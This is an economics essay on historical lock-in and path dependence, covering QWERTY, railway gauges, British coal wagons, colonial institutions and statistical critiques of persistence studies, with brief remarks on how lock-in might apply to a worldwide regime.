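Much of the dispute is about whether markets fail, and Liebowitz and Margolis have a strong case on that question. It matters less to people living under a bad arrangement. If leaving is too difficult, they stay, even if economists class their situation as second-degree path dependence rather than a market failure. The remedy also depends on an owner. A company that controls a video format can lose money on early customers because it will profit from later ones. Nobody owns democracy or the rule of law in this way, so nobody can subsidize their early adopters and profit later.

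The remedy worked in the case of video recorders. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and, as Liebowitz and Margolis recount, had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its small cassettes at first held only an hour of recording. The makers of the rival VHS format chose a bigger cassette, and RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, so Sony's lead of nearly two years had not locked the market in. Increasing returns did matter later. According to research that Puffert summarises, manufacturers and dealers backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so, and video shops finally drove Betamax out by stocking films for the bigger group of owners.

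### QWERTY against Dvorak

In the 1930s, August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard designed for speed. If it was as good as he claimed, QWERTY's survival would be a clear case of an avoidable loss. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing paid for the retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

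They eventually found a copy of the Navy report at the headquarters of a group that promotes Dvorak's keyboard. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, is partisan, but the faults it lists are serious. In the trial, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and went from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY, starting from 29 words a minute, and gained 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, ran the trial.

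That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. He retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speeds. He then trained them alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. In two smaller trials that Reason describes, typists also needed about 100 hours to break even. After 104 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before, and after 100 hours, typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6% of their old speed.

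Studies that leave out retraining find a small advantage for Dvorak. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, used a computer simulation of expert typing and found Dvorak only about 5% faster than QWERTY, which they thought too little to justify a change. According to Puffert, Norman later put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%.

If retraining takes 100 hours and raises speed by 5%, a typist needs another 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time. That is about a year of full-time work, or more than five years at an hour a day. A professional might find this marginally worthwhile, but Strong's result suggests that spending the same 100 hours practising on QWERTY would help at least as much.

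Dvorak makes most sense for children learning to type, because they have no old habit to lose. *Time* magazine reported that pupils at the University of Chicago's elementary school learned to type twice as fast on it. Liebowitz and Margolis object that such studies compared children of different ages and abilities, in classes of different lengths. *Time* also reported that more than ten years after the keyboard's invention, only 1,000 Dvorak machines had been sold, although most manufacturers offered them.

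Computers then removed the hardware cost of changing layouts. The Apple IIc had a switch that set its keyboard to Dvorak, and any modern computer can do the same in software. Hardly anyone uses the option, most likely because the gain is small and people still have to retrain. David was probably right that the order of events gave us QWERTY, though Puffert considers his evidence less than conclusive. But having QWERTY instead of Dvorak has done us very little harm.

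### Railway gauges

More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches, because George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle that used it. He then used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but don't think the gain would repay the cost of conversion.

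Using several railway gauges has done far more damage than using a slightly narrow one. Where two gauges meet, passengers have to change trains and workers have to move the freight across. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Early builders there and elsewhere planned mostly for local traffic and didn't foresee that their lines would join up.

North America solved the problem quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Some companies merged into systems that spanned several regions, and independent ones cooperated. Over two days in 1886, railways across the American South moved one rail about three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. The hard part was getting every company to do it at the same time, since one that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In Britain, the Great Western Railway kept its own broad gauge for over half a century,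 until 1892.

Other countries have waited much longer. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and the difference has become more expensive as the Spanish economy has grown closer to the rest of Europe, but the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred it. In Puffert's account, mixtures lasted where each gauge had spread over a large region before anyone saw the value of a common one. Wherever a country has settled on a single gauge, that gauge has been one of the earliest, so conversions have removed the costly mixture without reopening the original choice.

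### Coal wagons

Britain's small coal wagons are the strongest case of a lock-in that did real damage. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. The collieries owned many of them, and sidings and loading equipment across the country had been built to fit them. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimates that modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society on the investment. Nobody replaced them until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

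One reason was that the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons, so a gradual change didn't pay. The other was that nineteenth-century regulators, to protect wagon owners from the railways, had required the railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at fixed rates or to pay heavy compensation. The private return on new wagons was therefore too low, although the return to society was high.

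Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons, arguing that they delivered coal in the amounts customers wanted and cut road haulage costs. Scott answers that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and that her lower estimate of the savings comes mostly from assuming that ownership and the rules would have stayed the same.

This looks like the kind of avoidable loss that Liebowitz and Margolis thought nobody had found. Puffert thinks it may be, but nobody can be sure because Scott didn't estimate what it would have cost to change the law sooner. The case still counts against the more reassuring reading of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, that an arrangement that survives can't be very wasteful. Change was costly because of rules people had made, and a remedy followed quickly once the government changed them.

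### Cities without their rivers

Cities also have increasing returns, because firms and workers gain from being near each other. Puffert mentions Silicon Valley as a cluster that began partly by accident and then attracted more firms of the same kind. Liebowitz and Margolis apply their usual remedy to cities too, arguing that a landowner with a better site can offer low rents to the first firms and charge later ones more.

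In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin tested whether a city survives the loss of its original advantage. They studied places in the eastern United States where rapids had forced boatmen to unload their goods and carry them overland. Traders settled there, and some early factories used the falling water for power. Both advantages disappeared long ago, yet people still cluster at the same sites, as we would expect if residents now stay mainly because of each other.

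In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein used wartime bombing to test whether increasing returns lock in city sizes. Allied raids destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, but within about 15 years the typical city had returned to its old place in the ranking by size. If city sizes were accidents maintained only by increasing returns, a shock that large should have changed some of them permanently. Davis and Weinstein concluded that natural advantages largely determine where people concentrate, and that increasing returns affect how concentrated they become.

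The two results can be reconciled, because although the bombs destroyed buildings, the survivors still owned their land and could guess that their neighbours would come back. An arrangement, whether good or bad, may survive the destruction of nearly everything physical in it if people still expect each other to return to it.

### What ended them

Where an expensive lock-in ended, somebody usually coordinated the change. Railway companies in the American South did so by agreement, but changing the coal wagons took a government with the power to buy out both sides. Coordinators can also cause the problem, as British regulators did by protecting the wagon owners. The economist Robin Cowan, as summarised by Puffert, argues that something similar happened with nuclear power. In his view, the political value of showing peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War led to the hurried adoption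 of a reactor designed for submarines, and engineers' experience with it then kept better designs from catching up.

New technology has ended other lock-ins, especially when it let people keep most of what they had. Users of Microsoft's DOS operating system moved to Windows in large numbers, and Reason points out that they could keep their hardware, which they would have had to replace if they had moved to Apple's Macintosh. But a new technology can also preserve an old lock-in, as the computer did when it replaced the typewriter but kept its keyboard.

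Sometimes a lock-in ends because of an outside change that nobody intended. Farmers who control pests with predatory insects need their neighbours to do the same, because pesticide drifting over from the next field kills the insects. Whole districts therefore get stuck with one method or the other. Puffert describes research in which new pests, or pests that had become resistant to pesticide, sometimes ended these lock-ins.

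QWERTY and Stephenson's gauge are still in use after about 150 and 200 years, and the explanation in both cases is that hardly anyone would gain much from a change. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the longest-lived technological lock-ins tend to do little harm. But these are a few famous cases, and nobody has drawn a fair sample. The coal wagons also show that a very wasteful arrangement can last for decades if the people who could end it wouldn't receive the benefit.

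So a technology has no natural exit rate that we could measure once and apply elsewhere. The chance that it ends in a given year depends on how much people lose by staying, what it costs them to switch together, and whether anyone can organise the switch. AI might lower the cost of switching by making it easier to negotiate and to convert old systems. It would be harder to find someone to organise the move away from a world government. Parliament could end the coal wagon problem because it had authority over both the railways and the mines, but nobody would have authority over a regime that ruled the whole world.

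## How colonial institutions could outlast colonial rule

Colonial planters and mine owners lived off cheap labour, so they had good reason to defend the system that supplied it, whereas hardly anyone's income depends on keeping the QWERTY keyboard. Economists often trace Latin America's present problems to colonial times, even though slavery and the forced-labour systems of Spanish America vanished long ago and many countries in the region have since switched repeatedly between democracy and dictatorship. Increasing returns can't easily explain how colonial influence could last through those changes, but the interests of the planters and mine owners may help explain it.

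*De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains how institutions can change often while their economic effects stay the same. It distinguishes formal power, which comes from constitutions and electoral rules, from informal power, which comes from money, force and organisation. An elite that loses formal power in a reform but still profits from the old economic system can keep that system going by spending more on lobbying, bribery or intimidation.

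### The American South after slavery

The main example is the southern United States. Before the Civil War, income per person there was about 70% of the national level, and only 9% of southerners lived in towns, compared with 30% of people in the Northeast. The economy depended on slaves growing cotton, and many states made it illegal to teach slaves to read.

The North won the war, abolished slavery and gave freed slaves the vote. But the old landowning elite kept its land, its education and its ability to organise. It blocked plans to give land to freed slaves, and it regained political control after the last Northern troops left in 1877. Literacy tests, poll taxes and violence kept black people from voting. Southern farms kept using poorly paid, poorly educated workers, and as late as the 1940s income per person in the South was about half the national level.

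The war also destroyed a great deal of wealth, so the elite wasn't responsible for all of that gap. Abolition was an enormous change for the people it freed. But a low-wage farm economy that landowners controlled survived for most of a century after the North had defeated them.

### How an elite can cancel a reform

Acemoglu and Robinson give a simple model of this history. Suppose there are ten landowners and 1,000 workers. If the landowners control policy, they hold wages down and each gains R = 4. If the workers control it, wages are competitive and the landowners gain nothing.

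The landowners can buy informal power. If they spend S in total, their strength is φS, where φ is the amount of power that each unit of money buys. The workers' strength is a random amount ω, because nobody knows in advance how well so many people will organise, plus a fixed bonus η if the country is a democracy. The landowners win if

φS ≥ ω + η.

Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, which happens when

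φ × f(φS − η) × R = 1.

Here f is the probability density of ω, so f(φS − η) measures how likely a little extra strength is to decide the contest. In a dictatorship η is zero. Because φ and R are the same under both systems, φS − η must be the same. In a democracy, the landowners therefore spend just enough extra to cancel the workers' bonus, and they win exactly as often as in a dictatorship.

For example, let φ = 1 and R = 4, and let the chance that ω is below x be 1 − e⁻ˣ. The landowners' chance of winning is then 1 − 1/(φR), or 75%. In a dictatorship, the landowners spend about 1.39 in total. If democracy gives the workers a bonus of 1, the landowners spend about 2.39 and still win 75% of the time.

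The workers could spend money too, but none of them would come out ahead by doing so. If holding wages down simply transfers money from workers to landowners, the landowners' total gain of 40 costs each of the 1,000 workers only 0.04. A worker who paid for a campaign would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with the other 999.

Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that complete cancellation is a special case. If money buys less power in a democracy than in a dictatorship, the landowners win less often after the reform, though they still undo part of the reform.

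Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, extend the model by letting the winner also choose the next political system. Losing now hurts the landowners more, because they'll face stronger workers next time. A moderate increase in the workers' democratic bonus can therefore make elite rule more likely. Patience also makes it more likely, since landowners who care about the future invest more in keeping power. In another version, overthrowing a democracy is harder than controlling its economic policy. Elections may then continue for a long time while the landowners get the labour laws they want, which Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

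### What the mechanism needs

An elite can do this only if it is cohesive, gains a lot from control and faces opponents who struggle to organise. Cohesion matters even in the simple example. If democracy gives the workers a bonus of 2, a landowner who fought alone would have to spend 3.39 for a 75% chance of gaining 4, which isn't worth it. Each landowner will do what he expects the others to do, whether that is paying a share or giving up. Acemoglu and Robinson find that in the longer model, too, expectations can decide whether a democracy becomes permanent.

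The other two conditions suggest how to end the arrangement. With the bonus back at 1 and the landowners still acting together, a new technology that halves what they gain from cheap labour cuts their chance of winning from 75% to 50%. A crackdown on intimidation that halves what their money buys has the same effect. If both happen, their chance falls to zero and they stop spending.

Something like this happened in the South. Cotton-picking machines reduced the value of cheap labour, while black migration to the North, the civil rights movement and federal intervention made it harder for landowners to use their informal power. By contrast, reform worked quickly in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The revolution strengthened Parliament against the king and also abolished trading monopolies and other privileges, so the people who had profited from the old system had less power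 to resist the changes and less to gain by resisting.

Migration and federal intervention both depended on a world outside the South. Under a worldwide regime, workers would have nowhere else to go and no outside government could intervene. New technology would not always help workers either. The mechanical cotton picker weakened landowners who had profited from cheap labour, but AI that replaced nearly all labour might weaken the workers instead.

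### When the rulers change too

Sometimes the old elite loses power but its successors behave in the same way. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe as countries where new groups took over and kept similar policies. They call this the "iron law of oligarchy", a term they take from the sociologist Robert Michels. The new rulers inherit institutions that let a few people take from everyone else, and have little reason to dismantle them.

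*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) suggests three reasons why institutions might survive a change of rulers. First, courts and limits on government are costly to build. New rulers who inherit them avoid that cost, while rulers who inherit a system of extraction would have to pay to replace it. Second, a small ruling group has more to gain from extraction, because each member gets a larger share. Third, people who have invested in businesses or education under secure property rights will defend those rights.

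New rulers can revive colonial methods such as forced labour. Landowners in independent Mexico brought it back during a boom in sisal, a fibre crop, and it lasted until the revolution of 1910. Guatemala reintroduced it for coffee growing and kept it until 1945. Mobutu reinstated it in Zaire after Belgian rule ended.

This makes an exit rate harder to estimate. If the next rulers use the same methods, the fall of a regime doesn't end the arrangement, and counting fallen regimes would make bad arrangements look shorter-lived than they are.

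### Settler deaths and property rights

The model and these examples show that colonial institutions could persist, but not how much they matter for countries today. Simply comparing countries with good and bad institutions can't settle this. Rich countries can afford better courts, and the experts who score institutions may give rich countries higher marks because they are rich.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson needed an "instrument", meaning something that influenced institutions and affects present income only through them. They chose the death rates that Europeans faced in each colony. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and demanded the legal protections they had at home. In deadlier places, colonial powers more often set up states designed to extract gold, crops or labour. In the first year of one British settlement scheme in Sierra Leone, 72% of the European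 settlers died. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

The study covers 64 former colonies. Its measure of institutions is a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors were from having the government seize their property between 1985 and 1995. Most of the death rates come from records of soldiers, with some from bishops. The method has two steps:

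1. Use the death rates to predict each country's property-rights score.
2. Measure how income varies with the predicted score instead of the actual one.

If the instrument is valid, the second step removes the influence of income on institutions from the estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the scale multiplies income per person by about 2.6, while a direct comparison of countries gives 1.7. They attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the score, which lowers the estimate from the direct comparison. On their estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could increase its income as much as sevenfold in the long run, though Chile was more than 11 times as rich.

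The estimate depends on which countries are in the sample. Without the African countries, each point multiplies income by only about 1.8. Among African countries alone, the effect is no longer statistically significant with this measure of institutions.

Disease might also reduce income directly, which would make the instrument invalid. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever killed European newcomers far more often than local adults, who had usually acquired immunity as children. In Bengal and Madras, 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers died each year, compared with 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers. Controlling for malaria today lowers the estimated effect of a one-point improvement in institutions from multiplying income by 2.6 to multiplying it by about 2. They consider the lower figure an underestimate because countries with bad institutions are worse at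 eradicating malaria.

Another of their results is more relevant to lock-in than the sevenfold figure. A measure of the legal limits on rulers in 1900 explains only 20% of the variation in property-rights scores almost a century later. Both measures are rough, which probably hides some of the persistence. Even so, a country's institutions in 1900 were a poor guide to its institutions in the 1990s. The large effect on income comes mostly from how much institutions seem to matter, and much less from their persistence.

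### The dispute over the death rates

The death rates are the weakest part of the study. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a comment on the original paper, Albouy (2012) points out that only 28 of the 64 countries have rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues gave each of the other 36 countries a rate from a place they judged to have similar diseases.

Some of these choices look arbitrary. Seven countries, including Angola and Uganda, were assigned one of three rates from French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, came from an epidemic that killed 49% of an expedition in two months. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because it assumes that each soldier who dies is replaced.) The rates for 16 Latin American countries depend on the deaths of 19 bishops, whose death rate was multiplied by 4.25 to match the rate among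 French soldiers in Mexico.

Albouy also objects to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. The United States and Canada got barracks rates, while many poorer countries got campaign rates, which exaggerated the pattern under study. When he drops the 36 borrowed rates and adjusts for the source of the rest, the link between death rates and property rights virtually disappears.

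Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) object in their reply, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, that Albouy discards almost 60% of their countries. They say that he misclassified at least ten cases as campaigns or non-campaigns, and that soldiers did much the same things in both. They also argue that his result depends heavily on Gambia, which has a very high death rate but a surprisingly good score for institutions. If they leave Gambia out, or cap all death rates at 250 per 1,000, the link between death rates and institutions reappears even among the countries with their own death-rate data.

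The cap is a sensible correction. Hardly anyone would move to a place where a quarter of newcomers died each year, so whether the true rate was 250 or 2,940 makes little difference. But a result that depends on one country out of 28 is fragile. Europeans probably did build better institutions where they could live, and the history of settlement supports this independently of the statistics, but the sevenfold figure deserves much less confidence.

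The argument continued after the three economists won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. That October, the blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper the colonial origins of* (2024) relayed a colleague's complaint that the data also fit other theories, though the blogger hadn't examined the case himself.

### A boundary in Peru

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares neighbouring districts, because whole countries differ in too many ways to control for them all. Under the *mita*, from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made communities in part of Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men each year to work in the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica. Communities just outside the *mita* boundary were exempt.

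Land and climate usually change gradually from one district to the next. If living standards jump at the old boundary, and nothing else changes suddenly there, the mita is the most likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Dell estimates that, nearly two centuries after the forced labour ended, the mita still lowers household consumption in the affected districts by about 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points.

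Dell finds that districts under the mita historically had fewer large landowners than their neighbours, which doesn't fit the story of a landed elite that clings to power. People in the mita districts also had less schooling, and these districts have poorer road connections today. Large landowners may have helped the exempt districts by getting roads built to their estates. Migration could also have widened the gap if the people with the best prospects left the mita districts.

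So the effects of an institution can last without anyone defending it. A Peruvian village without a good road can stay poor even if nobody today wants the mita back. This kind of persistence should also be easier to end, because a government can build the road without having to defeat a powerful group.

### Sugar factories in Java

Forced labour left a different legacy in Java. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch made villagers there grow sugar cane for a network of factories, under what became known as the Cultivation System. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) studies the system's effects.

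First, they compare the areas around the old factories with other places where the Dutch could plausibly have built one. In *Colonial policies can result in economic growth* (2019), a summary from the journal's publisher, Dell reports that the areas near the factories are more industrialised today and have more public infrastructure. People there are also richer and have had more schooling.

Second, Dell and Olken use the boundaries of the land that supplied each factory, much as Dell had used the boundary of the mita. Villages that had to grow cane own more land in common than those just outside. They also have more schools and substantially more education, as they did in the past.

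These results don't show that Dutch rule was good for Java. Both comparisons are between places the Dutch governed, so neither shows how the island would have developed without Dutch rule. Some of the industry near the factories might have grown up elsewhere in Java without the factories.

Peru's mining system and the sugar system both forced people to work for a colonial power's profit, but mining left its districts poorer and sugar left its districts richer. The mines took men away from their villages, whereas sugar needed factories close to the fields. Later businesses could grow up around those factories, much as the American towns outlived their river trade. We can't tell from an institution's cruelty whether its lasting effects on income will be harmful.

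### Reversal and escape

Colonial rule also disrupted older patterns that might have seemed permanent. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) compares former colonies' present incomes with their prosperity in 1500, using urbanization and population density because there are no income figures for that year. The places that were relatively rich then are relatively poor now. This ranking shouldn't have reversed if geography fixed a country's prospects.

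Their explanation is that Europeans were more likely to introduce institutions in formerly poor places that encouraged people to invest. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues date the reversal in incomes to the nineteenth century, when societies with good institutions took advantage of industrialisation. If so, bad institutions had relatively little effect on these rankings for a long time, then did much more harm once a new technology rewarded investment. An entrenched arrangement can therefore become more harmful without changing.

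The finding is disputed. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) reports that a different, larger set of urbanisation figures shows a positive but statistically insignificant link between early and present prosperity. It also criticises the population figures for not measuring density on arable land. The reversal is at best weak evidence that colonial institutions reordered the world's economies.

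It is easier to show that a country can escape its colonial inheritance, because one clear case is enough. Japan ruled all of Korea until 1945. The North and the South then adopted opposite economic systems, and within a few decades the South was far richer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite South Korea in the 1960s as evidence of how much a country can gain by improving its institutions, and they deny that colonial policy determines institutions today.

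Australia escaped even earlier. Most of its first settlers were former convicts. Former jailers owned much of the land, and the law did little to protect anyone from them. The settlers demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives. Britain resisted at first but began to give way in the late 1840s. Unlike the opponents of the southern landowners, these settlers could claim the rights of British citizens from a government that recognised those rights.

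### What an income gap measures

A 25% gap between neighbouring districts after two centuries is remarkable, but it is small compared with how much incomes can grow. At 2% growth a year, a district that is 25% poorer than its neighbour reaches the neighbour's present income in about 15 years. A country with a seventh of another's income takes about a century. The neighbours may have moved further ahead by then, and the delay seriously harms people, including children whose growth is stunted. But a society that is decades behind another hasn't lost most of its long-term potential.

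These studies also don't measure how much the range of possible futures has narrowed. Dell's estimate is an average difference between two groups of districts, so it is compatible with the poorer districts eventually catching up or never doing so. It also can't provide an exit rate for the mita, because it measures the effects that remained after the mita ended in 1812.

The comparisons are also a limited guide to a worldwide lock-in. Dell could estimate the harm because some districts had been exempt, and South Korea could learn from richer countries and sell to them. If one set of institutions covered the whole world, people would have no exempt district to measure their losses against, and no richer country to learn from or sell to as they tried to recover.

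## Whether the statistics of historical persistence hold up

Dell's comparison of districts in Peru is one of dozens of *persistence studies*, which link differences between places today to events there long ago. Economists have linked low trust in parts of Africa to the slave trade, women's employment to the use of the plough, and votes for the Nazis to medieval pogroms. If these links are real, arrangements that ended centuries ago still shape how people live. But most of the studies compare one map with another, and maps of unrelated things can match closely.

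### Why unrelated maps look linked

Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose the north of a country is richer than the south and also had more monasteries in the Middle Ages. A hundred northern towns then look like a hundred pieces of evidence that monasteries made places rich. But the towns share a climate, a coast and trade routes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence. Anything else that was once more common in the north would seem to explain the north's wealth just as well.

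Economists usually judge a link by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move the estimate). If there is no effect, the t-statistic should be above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time, so economists call results beyond those values significant at the 5% level. Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4 or 5, which look far too high to be due to chance.

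Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested this with simulated data. They scattered 250 towns over a square and generated two maps, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". On each map, nearby towns had values about as similar as in real data, but neither map influenced the other. With standard errors that ignore location, 38% of the t-statistics were above 2 in absolute value, 21% were above 3 and 8% were above 4. A t-statistic had to reach 4.4 to be as rare as a t-statistic of 2 should be.

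This happens because similar neighbours add little information. The average over these 250 towns has about 20 times the variance it would have if the towns were independent, so it is only as precise as an average over about 12 independent towns. Many persistence studies adjust for location in some way, but in the simulations the common adjustments only partly solved the problem.

### Thirty studies retested

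Conley and Kelly then took one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. They first controlled for simple geographic trends, because many things change steadily across a map. For worldwide studies they used distance from the equator and region of the world, and for smaller areas they used a smooth curve in latitude and longitude. With these controls, ten of the 30 results were no longer significant at the 5% level, even with the original standard errors.

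Their placebo test keeps the real modern outcome but replaces the historical variable with computer-generated noise that clusters in the same way. The noise can't have caused the outcome, so it should look significant about 5% of the time. In 21 of the 24 studies where they could run the test, the noise looked significant more than 10% of the time. In a study of Jesuit missions in South America, it looked significant 59% of the time.

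The synthetic-outcome test instead keeps the real historical variable and replaces the modern outcome with a trend plus clustered noise. If the real t-statistic doesn't stand out from those for the invented outcomes, the original result is no stronger than we would expect from a modern map unrelated to the history. Fourteen of the 30 original results failed this test.

For their full correction, Conley and Kelly removed spatial trends by fitting a more flexible surface, which can rise and fall repeatedly both north–south and east–west. They then divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, and calculated standard errors treating only the regions as independent. With four regions, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to be significant.

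Only two of the 30 results remained significant at 5%. One links the Spanish Inquisition to lower incomes today, and the other links folklore to trust. Two more were significant at 10%, including the link between medieval pogroms and Nazi votes. Conley and Kelly also estimated 27 of the effects separately by region, and 18 had the opposite sign in at least one region.

### The colonial studies

None of the studies of colonial rule or the slave trade remained significant after the full correction. Each p-value in the table is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect.

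| Link | Original | With simple trends | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler deaths and property rights | Below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Urbanisation in 1500 and income today | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| The mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Direct British rule and fertiliser use in India | Below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Common law and creditors' rights | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |
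| Slave exports and income in Africa | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Jesuit missions and literacy | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The result for settler deaths is the most damaging, because Acemoglu and colleagues' whole argument depends on that link. Removing broad trends cut the estimated effect by more than half. This problem would remain even if every death rate were accurate, so it is separate from Albouy's complaints about the rates.

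The other results are less clear. Both slave-trade links and those for India and common law remained significant with simple trends. In the full correction, Conley and Kelly also added a control for malaria to one slave-trade study and controls for three Nigerian cities to the other, so the higher p-values in those two studies don't come only from how they treated location. For the mita, an appendix gives p-values from 0.06 to 0.19, depending on whether they use five, four or three regions. They retested Dell's finding about household consumption but not the one about stunted children.

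A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Suppose a study with four regions finds a 25% loss with a t-statistic of 1.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 25% to a loss of 75%, so the true effect could be zero or a much larger loss than the study estimated. Conley and Kelly themselves stress that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

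### The defence

In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) surveys the field and concludes that persistence is real. He was answering an earlier critique, which Kelly published alone in 2019. He also had a stake in the dispute, because he co-wrote the study of pogroms and Nazi votes.

Voth's main complaint was that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest regression in each paper. One of those papers links Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. Random noise beat its simplest regression 56% of the time, but only 1% of the time once Voth included all the original controls. This was a fair objection in 2020. Conley and Kelly have since used regressions with more controls, and the Prussian result still has a p-value of 0.12 after their full correction.

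Voth also objected that, of his five measures of antisemitism, Kelly had tested only the Nazi vote, which gave the weakest result. For attacks on synagogues in 1938, noise did better only 2% of the time. Conley and Kelly use the Nazi vote again, so this objection still applies.

Voth has moved towards his critics on the statistics. In 2020 he thought a standard correction invented by Conley was enough. Conley and Kelly found that it still produces too many false positives when neighbouring places are very alike. In *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (2025), Becker, Boll and Voth agree that standard corrections can fail in such cases.

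The guide by Becker and colleagues is the closest thing to a later reply, though it tests a different correction and uses American data on social mobility, not persistence studies. They report that significant results rarely disappear. Of the 22 links in their table that were significant before the correction, I count 14 that still are afterward. That is a loss of more than a third, which isn't rare, but the persistence studies did much worse under Conley and Kelly's method. Becker and colleagues planned to test influential studies next.

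Voth also accepts a correction to the size of effects. Early colonial institutions may have affected incomes in ways that don't depend on institutions today, for example through past investment in education. The usual method wrongly attributes all of this to today's institutions. According to Voth, correcting for it lowers Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate by 45%. The sevenfold gain they calculated for Nigeria would then be about threefold. In Kelly's earlier paper *Understanding Persistence*, basic checks for trends typically cut the effects in 25 studies by more than half.

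Voth's best evidence comes from studies that measure the same trait at both dates and suggest how people passed it on. For instance, children resemble their parents in how much they trust others and how willing they are to take risks. But in the German data he cites, parents' attitudes explain only 7–11% of the variation in their children's, which is a correlation of about 0.3. At that rate, less than 1% of the original difference would remain after four generations. Voth notes that families may pass on more than this calculation implies. Even so, something outside the family, such as schools or neighbours, probably has to reinforce a trait for it to last for centuries.

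Voth thinks researchers should now study when persistence breaks down. In Germany, medieval antisemitism predicted later persecution less well in towns that had received many migrants in the nineteenth century, and in old trading cities, where prejudice was expensive. Voth also describes research on Roman towns in Britain and France. The British towns collapsed after the legions left, and later ones grew up in places with better access to rivers and the sea. The French towns never disappeared, and many therefore stayed in places with worse access.

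### About 1% of the variance

Sevilla's *Persistence*, a critical review for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, tries to measure how strongly historical events are linked to modern outcomes by re-examining seven well-known papers and pooling their estimates. The average correlation was 0.28. For the studies that tried to isolate cause and effect, the average was 0.11, meaning that one standard deviation more exposure to a historical event changed a place's modern outcome by 0.11 standard deviations.

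It would be a mistake to read this as saying that the event explains 11% of the differences between places. If we measure both the event and the outcome in standard deviations, we can write

outcome = 0.11 × event + everything else.

The event has a variance of 1, so the first term has a variance of 0.11² = 0.0121, which means the event explains about 1.2% of the variance in the outcome. If outcomes follow a bell curve, one standard deviation of extra exposure would move a place from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Even the correlation of 0.28, which includes links that aren't causal, corresponds to only about 8% of the variance.

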